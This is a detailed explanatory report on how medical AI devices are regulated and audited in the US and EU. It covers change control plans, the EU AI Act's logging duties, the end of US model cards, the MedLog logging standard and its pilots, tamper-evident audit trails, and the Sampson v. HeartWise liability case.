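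Another disagreement is about products that patients use directly. The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume they are riskier, because an app that suggests questions for the next appointment is very different from one that changes a dose today. But Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and said current standards were too loose. She thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, which in her experience does not always happen.

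### No authorized generative AI device yet

The FDA does not appear to have authorized any generative AI device as of early December 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that there were none, and no later authorization seems to have been announced. Doctronic's agreement requires it to tell users that they are interacting with generative AI, so Utah has already let patients use this kind of software for prescriptions.

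Besides the two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, the FDA has given breakthrough designation to a generative tool from Modella AI that analyzes pathology images and clinical data. It has also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

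## Model updates and records required by law

Suppose triage software fails to flag a head scan that shows a bleed, the radiologist reads the scan hours later, and the patient dies. An investigator would want to know which version of the software processed the scan and whether the maker was permitted to sell that version. Both answers can be hard to find because the public clearance record describes the version that the maker tested for the FDA, and the hospital may have installed several updates since then, perhaps without logging which version processed which scan.

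### When an update needs a new clearance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But makers of AI software retrain their models, fix faults and add support for new scanners. A retrained model can give a different answer for the same patient even if the software looks the same.

The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets either criterion. If it decides that the change does not, it records its reasons in its own files and releases the update. The version in the investigator's case could therefore be legally on the market even though no FDA reviewer has examined it, and the only evidence of that might be a memo at the company.

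A change control plan is another way to update a device. It is a plan, authorized in advance, for specified model updates that then need no new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress added it to the device statute in 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. As Vecchione reported in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts:

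- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the new version, including the results it must achieve.
- An impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that a plan covers a change only if the maker carries it out exactly as authorized.

### An update inside the plan and one outside it

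Suppose the FDA cleared version 2.0 of the head-scan software with a plan that lets the maker retrain the model on new scans from the same types of scanner. The protocol reserves 400 scans for testing, 200 with a bleed and 200 without. A new version must flag at least 180 of the scans with a bleed and no more than 20 of those without.

The maker retrains the model on 20,000 more scans and calls the result version 2.1. That version flags 186 of the bleeds and leaves 184 of the clean scans unflagged. The maker can release it without a new submission if the maker also follows the plan's other steps, such as telling hospitals what changed.

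Version 2.2 also flags skull fractures. The plan doesn't mention fractures, and detecting them is a new intended use, so the maker needs a new 510(k) no matter how accurate the software is.

Retraining can also produce a version the plan does not cover. If a retrained model flagged 190 bleeds but left only 170 clean scans unflagged, it would miss the specificity target. The maker could not release that version under the plan, even if it reasonably thought that finding more bleeds was worth the extra false alarms.

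With a predetermined change control plan, an investigator can compare a version's test results with a target that the FDA accepted in advance. The maker's failed attempts also matter, because a weak version can pass by luck. If the target is to flag at least 180 of 200 bleeds, a model that detects 87% of bleeds in the long run would pass about one time in eight. If the maker tried five such models, each on a fresh set of scans, there would be almost an even chance that at least one would pass.

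The guidance also allows plans for local updates, which adapt the model to one hospital. Two hospitals could then have different models under the same product name, as already happens with Epic's sepsis software.

### How many devices have a plan

A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues covering 2023 to 2025 found that most makers of AI devices do not use change control plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. IntuitionLabs, using another consultancy's figure, reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances had a plan by 2025.

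Updates are much more common than plans. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. The two percentages cover different groups of devices, and some updates may not have changed the model. Still, makers probably released most updates on their own judgment or after a new clearance. A plan requires a maker to know before the first sale what it will want to change and what test results it will accept, which may explain why so few have one.

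### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs. An AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. In the Act's terms, the maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maker | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
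| 14 | Maker | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Maker | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires a medical device's log to help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use, but it does not list what the log must contain. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd, which must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A maker of head-scan software could probably comply with a log that recorded times, versions and scores but did not identify the images.

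Keeping logs for six months may be long enough to investigate a missed stroke, but that is not long enough for breast screening. An interval cancer may surface up to two years after screening, and by then the hospital could have deleted the logs needed to investigate it.

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may require a longer one, so a screening program would have good reason to keep its logs for years. A maker without logs might find it harder to defend itself under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Makers must keep a system's technical documentation for 10 years, so if the logs are deleted sooner, an investigator might be able to find out how a version worked but not whether it had processed a particular woman's mammogram.

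Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, judging by Qazi's trial of doctors who had AI training. Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every result or to record whether anyone did, so software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist could probably comply, provided staff can monitor it and switch it off.

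Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change that the maker described in its original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. This is similar to a US change control plan.

### Start dates for medical devices

The duties in the table do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

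Stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use, have an earlier date of December 2, 2027. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that this list may include some medical devices. The list includes triage of emergency patients, so a hospital with such software should check which date applies.

The European Parliament had proposed moving the device regulations to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The final text did not move them, so AI devices must comply with both the Act and the device regulation, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

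Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new mechanism that lets the European Commission reduce the overlap by limiting the Act's application where another law has equivalent requirements for AI. The current device regulation has no logging duty like the one in Article 12 of the Act, so it would be difficult to remove that duty through this mechanism.

Older products may be exempt from the duties for much longer, because the Act covers systems already on the market at the start date only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses how the amendments clarified this grace period. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit by the start date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. That gives makers a reason to put off major updates, and hospitals could be using software without the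 logs required of newer products well after 2028.

The proposed change to Rule 11 could also reduce the number of devices that must keep logs. Any software that dropped to Class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would not be high-risk on that ground.

### The rise and fall of the US model card

The United States government has just repealed its disclosure rule for predictive tools in health records. The rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for health record systems. Its decision support requirements started on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

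If a certified system came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, its developer had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. People called this information a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the tool's funding, intended use, training data, validation and known risks among these facts. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that the required facts included release and revision dates, and that developers could provide the information through a link.

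An investigator could use a revision date to check whether a tool had changed shortly before an accident. But the card described the tool in general and did not record its use on any patient. For conventional alerts based on published evidence, HTI-1 also required systems to let users export feedback that included the action taken. It did not require this for predictive tools, whose reasoning is usually harder to check.

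ONC proposed a later rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and all of the model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14 criteria. It still removes the model card requirements and the risk management duty, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

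According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software.

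The office is probably right about clinicians, who have little time to read about training data while treating a patient. Its argument about the FDA is weaker, because HTI-1 was one of the few federal rules that required makers to disclose anything about tools the FDA has not reviewed, such as Epic's sepsis model.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask for it again with every model update. A large hospital system may get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who could evaluate the answers.

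### Adverse event reports and recalls

US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors' offices are exempt, so a primary care practice that uses the diabetic eye test may have no duty to report a missed case. The requirements do not cover non-device software. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

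In one set of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm*. The review also cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had adverse event reports and 5.8% had recalls. Both rates were lower than those in earlier studies of other devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

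The lower rates do not show that AI devices are safer. Software that reorders a reading list cannot injure anyone directly, and staff may not recognize a missed finding as a device problem, especially if the label lists missed cases as a limitation. A few hundred reports across many products cannot be a full count of errors, because Viz LVO alone missed dozens of occlusions in one hospital network, though radiologists may have caught most of them in time.

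Reports rarely contain what an investigator would need to reconstruct a case. The standard form has fields for a device's model, lot and serial numbers and for its unique identifier, which should include the version number if the product is stand-alone software. It has no separate fields for the input, the AI's output or the clinician's response, so they appear only if someone includes them in the written description.

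*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. It found that much of the data was missing, with some columns empty, and that the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

The codes for device problems are also broad. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software problems in general. At that level, a program that crashed and a model that misread scans of older patients could be coded the same way.

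Recall notices are more useful for identifying versions. A US recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, and the notice usually lists the affected versions. If the investigator knows which version processed the head scan, the recall database may show whether the maker later found a fault in it, but it will not show which patients the fault affected.

### What each law lets an investigator reconstruct

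The table shows what the investigator could learn about one patient's case from the records that each set of rules requires.

| Rules | Model version | Input and output | Clinician's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance and change control plans | Whether the maker could sell it, but not whether it processed this scan | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Probably in the log | Output probably in the log, input uncertain | No record required |
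| HTI-1, until December 28, 2026 | Release and revision dates | General description only | Not recorded for predictive tools |
| US adverse event reports | Sometimes | Only if the reporter describes them | Only if the reporter describes it |
| US recall notices | Affected versions | Not recorded for individual patients | Not recorded |

None of these rules requires a record linking a predictive tool's output to what the clinician did next. Other records contain some of that evidence. According to Pennic, HTI-5 keeps the basic privacy and security requirements for health record systems, including logs of who opened a patient's record and when. The patient's record also contains the doctor's orders. The investigator could compare the times in these records with the vendor's log, if the vendor kept one and the clocks agreed, but would still not know whether the doctor had seen the AI's result.

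A Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments shows why it is useful to record both the AI's output and the human decision. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A hospital could calculate how often clinicians overrode a sepsis alert or a triage flag only if it stored each output with the clinician's response.

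## MedLog: a record of every use of a model

MedLog is a proposed standard for linking each output of a medical AI model to what clinicians did next and what happened to the patient. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and its first tests in three countries. The team includes Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's first sepsis model, and an employee of Epic. They took the idea from syslog, a common format that computers and network equipment use to send records of events to a central server.

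### What access logs leave out

Hospitals' health record systems already log clinicians' actions and when they happen, such as a nurse opening a chart or a doctor signing an order. The systems generate these logs as operational metadata, but researchers now also use them to study clinicians' workload and teamwork, and patient outcomes (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026, *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*).

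An access log tracks what people do in the health record, so it misses most of what a model does. Stroke triage software can analyze a scan at 2 a.m. without anyone opening a chart. If a doctor opens a page that shows a sepsis score, the log may show when she opened it, but not the score she saw, the version of the model that calculated it or the test results that went into it.

### The nine fields

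Each MedLog record covers one run of a model and has nine fields:

- **Header:** the record's identifier, the server, and the times when the system fetched the data and started the model.
- **Model:** the model's name and version, with links to its model card and a description of its training data.
- **User:** the person or program that started the run. In a hospital this is often a scheduled job.
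- **Target:** the patient, or a claim or appointment if the tool is administrative.
- **Inputs:** the data or prompt that the model received. For a large file such as a scan, an identifier is enough.
- **Artifacts:** intermediate results, such as confidence estimates or the documents a language model looked up. This field is optional.
- **Outputs:** the score, alert or text intended for people.
- **Outcomes:** the clinical actions and results that followed, as far as the hospital can find them.
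- **Feedback:** users' ratings, comments and responses.

MedLog's description of the model field does not mention alert thresholds, so a hospital should record them explicitly. In the United States, there may be no model card to link to once the rule requiring such cards ends.

### How messages build a record

Nobody knows the outcome when the model runs, so MedLog builds each record from separate messages. Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group behind the project, defines five message types in its *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)*: start, artifact, output, outcome and feedback. The start message contains the first five fields and creates an event identifier. Later messages refer to that identifier, so the hospital can add an outcome months afterwards.

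The draft specification gives every message its own identifier but makes the two identifiers that connect messages optional. An outcome message could therefore apparently meet the specification without identifying the run it belongs to. To prevent this, a hospital would need to require at least one of the connecting identifiers.

The system sends the start message before the model finishes, so a run that crashes still leaves a record with inputs but no output. When stroke triage software sends no alert, an investigator could therefore use the log to tell a negative result from a crash. The investigator could also identify a rejected scan if the software reported the rejection as an output. A scan that never reached the software would leave no record, so the hospital would have to compare the log with the scanner's own list to find it.

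### A record of one stroke alert

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital at night with a weak left arm, and his CT angiogram goes to software that works like ContaCT. It alerts a neurologist, who decides that there is no clot and dismisses the alert. In the morning the man is worse, and a second scan shows a blockage. The invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How sure the link is |
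|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 7f3a; scan fetched 02:13, run started 02:14 | Certain |
| Model | Stroke triage 3.2, threshold 60 mm | Certain, if the vendor reports the version correctly |
| User | The hospital's image-routing program | Certain |
| Target | The patient's record number | Certain, if the scan has the right label |
| Inputs | Identifier of the CT angiogram | Certain |
| Artifacts | Visible length of artery: 48 mm | Certain |
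| Outputs | Alert and preview sent to the neurologist's phone, 02:16 | Certain that the system sent them |
| Feedback | Neurologist dismissed the alert at 02:26: "old narrowing, no clot" | Certain, because she responded inside the alert |
| Outcomes | Neurologist opened the full scan, 02:21 | Inferred from timing |
| Outcomes | Second scan showed a blockage, 09:40; thrombectomy, 10:55 | Certain that they happened, but their connection to the alert is inferred |

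The neurologist probably opened the full scan because of the alert, but a colleague might have phoned her about the same patient at 02:20. The blockage could be one she missed or a clot that formed later. An expert can't tell which from the record alone, but can use it to find exactly which images to look at again and which version of the model to rerun.

Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong the evidence is for each link between a model's use and an outcome, since a doctor's own statement is better evidence than two events close together in time. This would be especially useful in a dispute, when a chronological list can easily be mistaken for a chain of causes.

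### Four deployments

| Place | The model's task | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Detect worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego, US | Fill in reports on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York, US | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

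New York supplied 93% of the records, but its model helps staff with scheduling. The San Diego model produces reports for Medicare, and in Vietnam the alerts went to a study doctor who was not treating the patients. Bern was the only site where the treating doctors received a model's warnings, so most of the evidence on linking an output to clinical action comes from 212 patients.

### Bern: early alarms and old test results

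The Bern model, BEACON, estimates the risk that a patient's circulation or breathing will soon fail. It recalculates the risk every five minutes, which produced an average of over 1,000 records per patient. The hospital was running a randomized trial of whether its alerts improve outcomes such as 28-day mortality, and MedLog covered the patients whose doctors received the alerts.

Doctors complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Researchers found in the log that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. Alarms in that hour were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. Doctors are usually at the bedside then, so the hospital stopped sending them BEACON's alerts during that hour. The rule seems sensible, provided the hospital keeps logging the suppressed alerts.

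The log also showed a problem that doctors had not noticed: BEACON gave deteriorating patients lower risk scores when their laboratory results were old. The model relies partly on lactate, a blood measurement that often rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might mistake a falling score for recovery when the model lacked recent data.

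Doctors tend to order more tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness. Researchers had looked for this effect while developing BEACON and found it minor, but their analysis excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing. Possible remedies could include showing the age of the test next to the score, or withholding the score when the test is too old.

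Alerts may also change how often doctors test. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of matched periods without an alarm. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). Noori and colleagues caution that the patient's decline could have prompted both the alarm and the test. The trial's control group could help separate the two explanations, but this MedLog analysis did not include it.

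BEACON was also less accurate for women, with an AUROC for circulatory failure of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for men. The group included only 64 women, so the difference needs to be checked in more patients.

### Vietnam, San Diego and New York

In Vietnam, the alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because the training data included few recovering patients. The system created a MedLog record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log did not cover every use. It could help researchers find false alarms, but not patients who got worse without an alert. A study doctor annotated 1,105 of the records. In one patient, the doctor had dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade.

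In San Diego, a language model read patients' notes and answered each of 17 questions several times. Pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% when the question was whether the patient had severe sepsis. Answers that agreed could still be wrong. Because a rerun can give a different answer, keeping the model version may not be enough to investigate a language model's mistake. The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues for logging on these grounds.

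The New York model, made by Epic, had a mediocre AUROC of 0.646. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of predictions, so the error would not have shown up in an overall accuracy figure. During severe weather, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.084. These findings have little to do with treatment, but they show that a large health system can log millions of predictions and use them to find where a model performs poorly.

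### Existing standards

Much of what MedLog collects can be recorded in formats that hospitals already have. One is the structured report in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. It is a file of coded findings or measurements stored alongside a scan. Radiology departments have long used these reports for ultrasound measurements, and some now use them for AI results, according to Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics*. Some AI vendors still deliver results in nonstandard formats, which are harder to search or compare.

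Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes guides to using such standards together. Its *AI Results* profile specifies how to store an AI imaging finding in DICOM, send it to other systems and display it. In the stroke example, the 48 mm measurement could be stored in the image archive with the scan, where any compatible viewer could show it.

The doctor's response still has to be recorded. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*, a proposal by Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), said that a user must validate AI findings and that the hospital must record the validation. It led to a separate profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*, for recording a reader's assessment of each result. The neurologist's "no clot" could then be stored as a coded rejection that other programs can read.

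FHIR, the HL7 standard for exchanging health records, has two relevant types of entry. An AuditEvent records who did what and when, such as the neurologist opening the scan at 02:21. A Provenance entry records where a piece of information came from, for example that version 3.2 produced an alert from a particular scan. MedLog would link these entries with one identifier, so an investigator wouldn't have to match them by patient and time.

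### Records that show tampering

After an injury, a doctor, hospital or vendor might be tempted to alter the log. One protection is to link entries by hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data gives a completely different code. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, the hash of entry *n* is

*hₙ* = hash(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*).

If someone changes the time of the neurologist's dismissal from 02:26 to 02:36, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

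Wu, Nagori and colleagues built such a chain at Duke University and describe it in *ClinGuard* (2026). Their system checks actions that an AI agent proposes, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility, before they are carried out. It signs and logs each decision. MedLog's specification describes write-once messages but does not appear to require hashes.

Wu and colleagues call their log tamper-evident rather than unchangeable, because an administrator with full access could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the end of the chain. ClinGuard's design therefore requires the hospital to send the latest hash to an outside witness at regular intervals, so that a rewritten chain would not match the witness's copy. The design also calls for write-once storage and a read-only copy for oversight staff, which matter most for entries made since the last hash was sent.

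Keeping and checking the log takes little computing time. In a test on one workstation, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two thirds of a second. At that rate, checking all of New York's records would take about 20 seconds.

The hash chain doesn't check whether entries are correct, so it will preserve a wrong version number if the vendor's software reports one. An investigator may also need to know who approved version 3.2 and who chose the 60 mm threshold. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording such approvals in the same tamper-evident trail as technical changes. They point out that this information is often scattered across vendor documents, system settings and emails.

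### Privacy and storage

A MedLog record can combine a patient's identity, clinical details and a clinician's behavior, so a leak could be at least as damaging as a leak of health records. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting MedLog records with the same access controls as health records, and storing pointers to clinical data instead of copies. Bern stored references to cells in its research database.

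Pointers reduce the privacy risk and the storage needed, but they can weaken the evidence. If the laboratory corrects a lactate value the next day, the pointer may lead to the corrected value instead of the one the model used. The hospital would have to keep the old values, or at least store a hash of the original input so that reviewers could detect the change.

Noori and colleagues expect MedLog to need gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day per hospital. They suggest detailed logging during pilots and after updates, and sampling at other times. Sampling works for monitoring average performance but is poor for investigating individual cases. A hospital that kept a random 1% of its records would have a 99% chance of lacking the one for the man with the stroke. Keeping only high-risk cases has a similar problem, because the software may rate a missed stroke as low-risk. A better compromise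 is to keep a short record of every run and sample only the large artifacts.

Vendors worry that a large set of inputs and outputs could help a competitor copy their model. Contracts can forbid such copying, but a vendor may still resist detailed logging.

### Surveillance and lawsuits

Clinicians may reasonably fear that managers will use the log to judge them, since researchers already use ordinary access logs to measure how clinicians work. Noori and colleagues want clinicians to be well represented on the bodies that govern MedLog, and want hospitals to present it as a tool for learning. Reassurance will not help much if a hospital ranks its doctors by how often they override alerts. Some doctors would probably start accepting alerts they disagree with, making the log a less accurate record of their judgment.

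Hospitals can't rely on clinicians to volunteer feedback either. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations in five months. Users gave less feedback than in the one-month pilot. In August 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network can collect detailed accounts from many hospitals, but only of problems that somebody noticed and reported. A log also includes the uneventful runs, which a hospital needs to calculate an error rate.

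In a lawsuit, the record of the stroke alert could help either side. The neurologist's lawyer could use it to show that she opened the full scan and gave a reason for her decision, while the patient's lawyer could use it to show that she rejected a warning that may have been correct. Researchers have used mock juries to study how jurors treat a recorded disagreement.

Noori and colleagues propose keeping MedLog outside the legal medical record. Its data could still be used in court, because US courts can order parties to hand over many other kinds of relevant documents. But keeping it separate could make it harder for patients to get a copy without suing. Noori and colleagues also suggest including MedLog data in the health records that patients can download, which would be fairer to patients.

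Doctors may benefit more from a log than they expect. In November 2026 the AMA published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and health care organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Dividing responsibility in a real case requires knowing whose part failed. If no alert reached the neurologist because the software had crashed, a log could prove it. Without one, investigators would have to rely mostly on her notes.

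### Seeing an output and acting on it

A log can show that a doctor opened an alert, but not that she read or believed it. If she then orders a test, she may have already decided to do so, or learned about the patient from a nurse. Asking her for a reason when she responds helps, but it takes time, and her answer may not be accurate.

A hospital can randomly withhold some alerts, as in the MetroHealth sepsis trial, and compare what doctors do with and without them. This can show that alerts lead to more tests on average across a group of patients, but not whether a particular doctor ordered a particular test because of an alert, which is often what a court wants to know.

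### What is in use

| Standard or system | Status |
|---|---|
| DICOM structured reports | Long in routine use for measurements; some vendors use them for AI |
| IHE's AI Results profile | Trial version, which 13 vendors tested between 2022 and 2025 |
| IHE's AI Result Assessment profile | Trial version since June 2025 |
| MedLog | Open draft with four pilots |
| ClinGuard | Proof of concept, not used in patient care |

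The vendor count comes from a tracking sheet kept by IHE, which considered finalizing the AI Results profile in 2025 but did not. Kammerer (2025) gives the start date for the assessment profile. In June, Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) still listed only the four pilots. No regulator appears to require MedLog, and the EU's upcoming logging requirement does not prescribe its format.

ClinGuard is the furthest from clinical use. Wu and colleagues tested it on synthetic and de-identified patient records, and none of the agent's proposals passed every check, partly because the data lacked required forms. The researchers plan a randomized trial at Duke.

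The American College of Radiology has a related project called Assess-AI. Its specification, *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024), covers AI results and final radiology reports, and supports structured reports based on the IHE profile. Comparing the AI results with the final reports could show how often radiologists and the software disagree, but a final report alone would not show whether the radiologist had seen the AI's result before writing it.

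A hospital could start using MedLog without waiting for a regulator or other hospitals. It can install the logging where its systems send data to a model, and a minimal record needs only the header, model and outputs fields. This would not capture a doctor's use of a chatbot on her own phone. It would also depend on vendors to report the correct model version and threshold, so the hospital should require that in its contracts.

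## The HeartWise case and who pays for a harmful recommendation

An audit trail can help establish what went wrong, but it doesn't settle who pays. Few appeals courts have ruled on software that helped assess a patient. The Alabama Supreme Court did so in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (opinion on Justia), a lawsuit over the death of a 29-year-old man.

### Joshua Sampson's heart tests

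Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health. It licensed a heart screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

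On August 21, 2015, clinic staff gave Sampson the program's full set of up to 31 tests. The staff sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software. The software applied protocols developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota and labeled each result normal or abnormal. No independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

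One of the tests was a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Saylor testified that he did not believe HeartWise received the images, only the measurements. He also testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. Saylor read the EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. A cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow said the recording was too poor to interpret.

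HeartWise's report put the ultrasound measurements in the normal range. On September 18 a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, in effect gave him "a clean bill of health". He collapsed at home on October 5 and died that day. A private autopsy found that he died of a heart rhythm disturbance caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle thickens.

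Under the license, HeartWise would process the patient reports and send them to the clinic to help the doctors. Isaac Health "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" (clause 2.4), and nothing in the agreement restricted the clinic from practicing medicine as it had before (clause 7.6).

### What the court decided

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors. The trial judge granted summary judgment to all of them, ending the case without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

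| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial judge to rule on it |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson relied on the company's website |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | He had already arrived for his tests when he saw its HeartWise sign and brochures |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | The alleged mistakes were in medical work that belonged to the doctors |

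The first result was procedural. The court ruled that the widow could still try to prove that the doctors had been careless, but it did not find that they had been.

The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. Under the license, the company had to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report. The justices accepted that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, but the only mistakes within HeartWise's responsibilities were wrong data entry and inaccurate protocols. In her complaint, the widow instead accused HeartWise of misreading the tests, failing to diagnose the disease and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist.

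The widow's own experts also weakened the claim. The cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties, and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said he was not criticizing HeartWise. On appeal, the widow's lawyers argued that the program's design was negligent, but they had not put this in the complaint and no expert had said it. The alleged errors also concerned medical care, which Alabama regulates through a malpractice statute. Both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

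The fraud claim was different because it concerned what HeartWise had told the public. In court, the company described its program as a screening tool that did not diagnose, but its brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the HeartWise website together before booking.

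Justice Greg Cook dissented on this point. Sampson had written on the intake form that he heard about the clinic from his sister, and he had not ticked the box for the internet. The majority thought the evidence was mixed enough to go to a jury. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those arguments before the trial judge.

### How far the ruling applies to AI

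The developer escaped liability partly because the HeartWise license left final decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives only this reason, but there were others, and the license term did not end the fraud claim. A vendor that copied the license would not be safe on that ground alone.

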